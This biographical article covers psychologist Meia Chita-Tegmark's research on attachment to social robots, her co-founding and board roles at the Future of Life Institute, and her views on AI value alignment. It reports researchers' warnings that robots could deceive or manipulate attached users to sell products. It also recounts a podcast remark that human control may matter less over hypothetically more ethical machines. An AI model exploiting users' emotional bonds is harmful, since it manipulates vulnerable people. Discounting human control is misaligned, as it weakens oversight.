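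Attachment usually takes longer to form than trust, which can form in minutes. Chita-Tegmark wrote about attachment with Nicholas Rabb, Theresa Law and Scheutz, first in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) and then in *Examining attachment to robots* (Law et al., 2022), a review of the benefits and dangers. In the review, they listed companionship and greater well-being among the possible benefits. They added that a person attached to a robot may interact with it more naturally, accept it more readily and get more out of it.

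The mildest danger on their list is that people will use the robot badly. Someone fond of a robot might hesitate to send it into a dangerous place, even if that is its purpose. They considered one-way emotional bonds, deception and unconscious influence more serious. Scheutz had written about such bonds years earlier, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, when the robots in people's homes were mostly vacuum cleaners and toy dogs. Even their slight autonomy encouraged owners to treat them as agents, and Scheutz warned that a company could exploit the bond to sell things. A robot need not have the guilt or empathy that might hold back a human friend.

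The benefits and dangers are hard to separate because they have much the same cause. If a patient takes their medicine because they are fond of the robot that reminds them, that fondness could also lead them to buy what the robot recommends. Law and colleagues proposed rethinking what kind of relationship people should have with social robots, to keep some of the benefits while limiting the harm, rather than avoiding attachment altogether. They also offered guidelines for design and use. The robot in Chita-Tegmark's 2020 framework is one possible model, since its job is to strengthen a patient's ties with other people. It would still have influence, as the experiment with the patient reports suggests, but the patient would need it less as a friend.

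Prescott and Robillard, in *Are friends electric?*, gave less weight to the bond being one-way. They preferred to judge a relationship with a robot by its effects on the person rather than by what the robot is or lacks. On this view, a lonely person might benefit from a robot that feels nothing for them. Deception and manipulation are a problem on either view, because they can harm the person whatever the robot feels.

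Live studies over weeks or months are needed to learn how often people become attached to robots and what happens when they do. For *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), van Maris, Zook and colleagues ran one in two retirement villages, where older adults met a robot eight times over four weeks. The robot showed emotion with some participants and not with others. Attachment ranged from low to medium, did not grow over the four weeks, and was no stronger when the robot showed emotion. These results are mildly reassuring about robots that people meet for scheduled lessons, but they are weaker evidence about a companion robot kept in someone's home. The researchers also relied on questionnaires, which they considered insufficient.

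The evidence is still sparse. Mitchell and Jeon's systematic review of attachment to robots included only 30 studies. In 2024 the CNRS Ethics Committee, which advises France's national research centre, called for large, long-term studies in realistic conditions to examine the bonds people form with their robots and how widespread robot use affects relationships between humans. Chita-Tegmark had explored that effect in 2019 using a few lines of text on a screen.

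## Co-founding the Future of Life Institute, board role and public views

Chita-Tegmark had worked on the risks of new technology for several years before she studied robots at Tufts. In March 2014 she founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Viktoriya Krakovna, who went on to research AI safety at Google DeepMind. They wanted to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale harm. Much of their concern was with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

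Some accounts of the founding call Chita-Tegmark a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts, but in 2014 she was still a doctoral student at Boston University. The same accounts place Krakovna at DeepMind, but she had only recently started there when she appeared on the Future of Life Institute's year-end podcast, *FLI 2016* (2016).

### The launch and her part in it

The institute launched publicly on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion in an MIT auditorium, moderated by the actor Alan Alda, according to Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*. On the panel, which included no psychologist, the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu covered synthetic biology and personal genetics, and Andrew McAfee of MIT covered the economic effects of new technology. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, covered near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn covered the long-term future of AI.

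In their recollections, the other founders say little about what Chita-Tegmark did. Aguirre told the podcast AXRP (2025) that he, Tegmark "and a few others" had started thinking about transformative technologies when human-level AI still seemed decades away, which made the subject "pleasantly abstract". Tegmark said he got involved because of a New Year's resolution for 2014 to stop complaining about things he was making no real effort to change.

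In a Future of Life Institute profile of 28 March 2019, Chita-Tegmark credited her husband, Max Tegmark, with exciting her about how intelligence works, in brains or machines, and with making her enthusiastic about activism. She said it took her longer to see what she could contribute. She was the only founder with a background in social science and at first saw this as an impediment, but later came to believe that the group needed that perspective.

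### Treasurer and board secretary

ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the organisation's US tax filings, lists Chita-Tegmark as treasurer from 2014 to 2022 and as board secretary from 2023. Her profile on the institute's website still listed her as board secretary in August 2026.

| Year | Her title | Her pay | Institute's total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Treasurer | $0 | $22,410 |
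| 2015–2020 | Treasurer | $0 | $0.5 million to $3.0 million a year |
| 2021 | Treasurer | $0 | $16.1 million |
| 2022 | Board treasurer | $91,827 | $379.0 million |
| 2023 | Board secretary | $27,077 | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | Board secretary | $0 | $17.4 million |

She therefore worked without pay in nine of those eleven years. The figures do not show what the two payments were for. In 2022, the year of the larger payment, the institute paid Tegmark $466,421 and Aguirre $391,144. The 2024 filing also lists Aguirre as board secretary, probably by mistake, since he was board treasurer the year before.

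A nonprofit's treasurer oversees its accounts and budget. The secretary keeps the minutes and official records and gives notice of meetings. Neither office normally carries special authority over policy, which the directors decide together by approving budgets, choosing the executive director and setting the organisation's direction.

In *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), another year-end podcast from the Future of Life Institute, Chita-Tegmark said that as a co-founder she was involved in many of the decisions about which projects to pursue, and that she was then focusing on the website and public outreach. She called her research at Tufts her day job.

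Two years later the institute received a gift of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, and its net assets rose from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537 million at the end of 2021. In 2022 it granted $372.7 million to other charities, according to its accounts, and it finished that year with $11.6 million. It also recorded about $214 million in losses on asset sales over the two years, probably largely because the cryptocurrency lost value before the institute sold it. Chita-Tegmark was treasurer throughout, but the filings do not describe her part in managing the gift or choosing who received the grants.

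The five founders are the only directors listed in any of the filings. Tegmark is now chair, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark*, and Aguirre is the paid executive director. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, who are a couple, hold two of the five seats, short of a majority. US tax filings include a question about family relationships among a nonprofit's directors, but the law does not forbid such relationships.

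A lack of outside directors matters more when money comes from a closely connected source. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* record that the Lightcone Foundation provided $45.2 million in 2025, more than 99 per cent of the institute's income. Aguirre also sits on that foundation's board. The directors best placed to question such an arrangement, or his performance as executive director, founded the institute with him. The auditors found that the accounts gave a fair picture of the finances, but that finding does not cover how independently the board works.

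The board has overseen a shift from funding research towards public campaigns. In 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, using part of a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher whose work the letter cited, objected that it served the priorities of the institute's supporters and ignored harm that AI was already doing, although the letter mentioned propaganda and job losses. In October 2025 the institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 called for human control of AI, limits on the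 concentration of power and legal responsibility for AI companies. More than a million people had signed it by September.

Chita-Tegmark is not among the prominent signatories of the letter, the statement or the declaration, and Aguirre explained the 2025 statement in public. As a director, she shares responsibility for what the institute does, but her role is not evidence that she wrote any of these texts or agrees with everything in them.

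### Psychology and the alignment of AI

Her views are easiest to find in the institute's own podcasts from 2016 to 2019. Her colleagues asked the questions, so her answers met little opposition.

On the Future of Life Institute's December 2016 podcast, she said she wanted social scientists to investigate what AI would do to people. She asked how people could stay psychologically well if AI displaced many jobs, and whether the elderly and the poor would be left behind. She also wondered when people should withdraw from technology, and whether ever more personalised services would leave them any privacy. One of her highlights of the year was a conference at New York University where, she recalled, the audience fell silent after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked whether human-level AI would make people happy.

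A year later, in December 2017, she and Lucas Perry, a colleague with a background in philosophy, helped to organise a discussion of this kind at a workshop in Long Beach, California, held with the Berggruen Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The subject was value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human goals and values. Perry (2017) wrote in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* that the conversation had so far been mainly among technical researchers. Chita-Tegmark led the session on near-term problems, including self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, discrimination and privacy.

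She argued on the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017) that other disciplines should be involved because someone has to decide whose values to use, whom to consult and how to collect their preferences before anyone can build human values into a machine. The workshop did not settle these questions. She later recalled a roboticist who begged the ethicists to "just tell me what to implement in my system", while the ethicists wanted the engineers to explain which ethical problems they thought they faced. Perry recalled that the participants could not even agree on the minimum conditions for safely deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities.

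Chita-Tegmark set out her fullest argument on the Future of Life Institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018). She argued that people already find it hard to align their goals with one another's, that their instincts prepare them poorly for relations between groups, and that AI adds another party. She also doubted that people could tell a machine what they want. Some preferences may be unconscious, and others compete, so choosing between them takes self-control. Someone trying to quit smoking, for example, also wants a cigarette, and a machine that learned only from their purchases would infer that they want to smoke.

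She applied this doubt to inverse reinforcement learning, which she described as rewarding an AI for getting good feedback from a human. That description better fits learning from human feedback. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. Her objection applies to both methods, because people's feedback and behaviour can both misrepresent what they would want on reflection.

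Chita-Tegmark wanted AI to do more than learn people's values correctly, because people often fail to act on the values they hold. She wanted it to help them become "what we should be, not just what we are". This is a much more demanding goal than alignment with existing preferences. A system meant to improve people needs a standard of improvement, which again raises the question of whose values to use. She suggested that AI might also help answer ethical questions, but people would still need a way to tell good moral advice from bad.

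The host, Ariel Conn, raised a related question from a book by Paula Boddington, asking why people should insist on always controlling AI if they need it to make better moral decisions. Perry said he would see little point in human control over machines that were more ethical than people. Chita-Tegmark agreed that control would probably not be so important in that case. In the meantime, she considered it very important and warned against taking humans out of the loop before they had tested a system properly.

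Her condition would be hard to meet, because the testers would have to recognise a morality better than their own before handing over control, and by her own account people have limited insight even into what they want. The institute's 2026 declaration lists keeping humans in charge as the first of its five principles. This does not necessarily conflict with her remark, which she made eight years earlier about a hypothetical machine.

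She was also concerned about AI that does exactly what people ask. On the Future of Life Institute's 2017 podcast, she discussed enfeeblement, computer scientist Stuart Russell's term for the loss of abilities that people stop using once machines do the work. She thought psychologists could help design machines that strengthen people instead. Her 2020 proposal for robots that support a patient's contact with other people is one example.

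She saw universities and funders as part of the problem because they organise their work by discipline. In 2018 she called for grants that cross those boundaries and for courses that teach ethics and psychology to engineers, and AI to social scientists. She and a friend had looked for interdisciplinary courses on the effects of AI on society and counted only five or six in the world, though the count was informal and is now several years old.

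### Fears, hopes and women in the field

In 2018, she was most frightened that intelligence might be too easy to create. She kept asking Tegmark whether anything in the laws of physics prevented it, and he and other physicists told her that nothing seemed to. Evolution took a very long time to produce human intelligence, but she thought this was probably because it was also selecting for other things, such as body size and low energy use. Her argument is a good reason not to judge how hard AI is to build by how slowly intelligence evolved. It doesn't show that progress must be fast, since something physically possible can still take engineers a long time.

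She was hopeful because people are building AI themselves. Russell compares AI's arrival to an alien civilisation announcing that it will land in 50 years. Chita-Tegmark pointed out that, unlike with the aliens, humanity can still decide what AI will be like. She also saw humans as an existential risk to themselves, and said they have built more than enough nuclear weapons to destroy the planet.

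One of Chita-Tegmark's warmest memories of the institute's work was of time spent with the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who prevented the launch of a nuclear weapon during the Cuban missile crisis. In 2017 the institute gave its first Future of Life Award in his honour. Arkhipov had died, so his daughter and grandson came to London to accept it. Chita-Tegmark travelled with them by train to Cambridge, looking at the family photographs they had brought from Moscow and hearing what he had been like as a father and grandfather.

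In the 2019 profile she admitted that her work was often gloomy, since she thought about existential risk at the institute and about disorders that make social life harder in her research. She hoped to study people who were exceptional for their talents or experiences, such as extreme altruists or extremely happy people. She also wanted to find a technology that made an already good experience substantially better, whereas so much of her work was about fixing problems. She said that people and their psychology made her hopeful about the future, but also very pessimistic.

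The profile belongs to *Women for the Future*, a series of interviews with women who work on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and similar problems. Chita-Tegmark advised women entering the field to be brave, because "we can't let it be shaped by men alone". Others in the series mostly encouraged women to trust their abilities or follow their interests. The doctoral student Marie-Therese Png argued that under-represented groups notice things that others miss. Chita-Tegmark's stated reason was that the world belongs to women too. On that view, women should share in the decisions even if they would decide exactly as men do. Her own experience as the only social scientist among the founders is closer to Png's argument, since she brought a perspective the group had lacked.

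Her later appearances seem to have been more optimistic in theme. Her biographies for WISE in 2019 and for the University of Colorado's Conference on World Affairs in 2021 both describe the institute as an organisation "focused on positive uses of technology" and do not mention extinction. For WISE, which is about education, she expressed a particular interest in how AI and robots could help young people.
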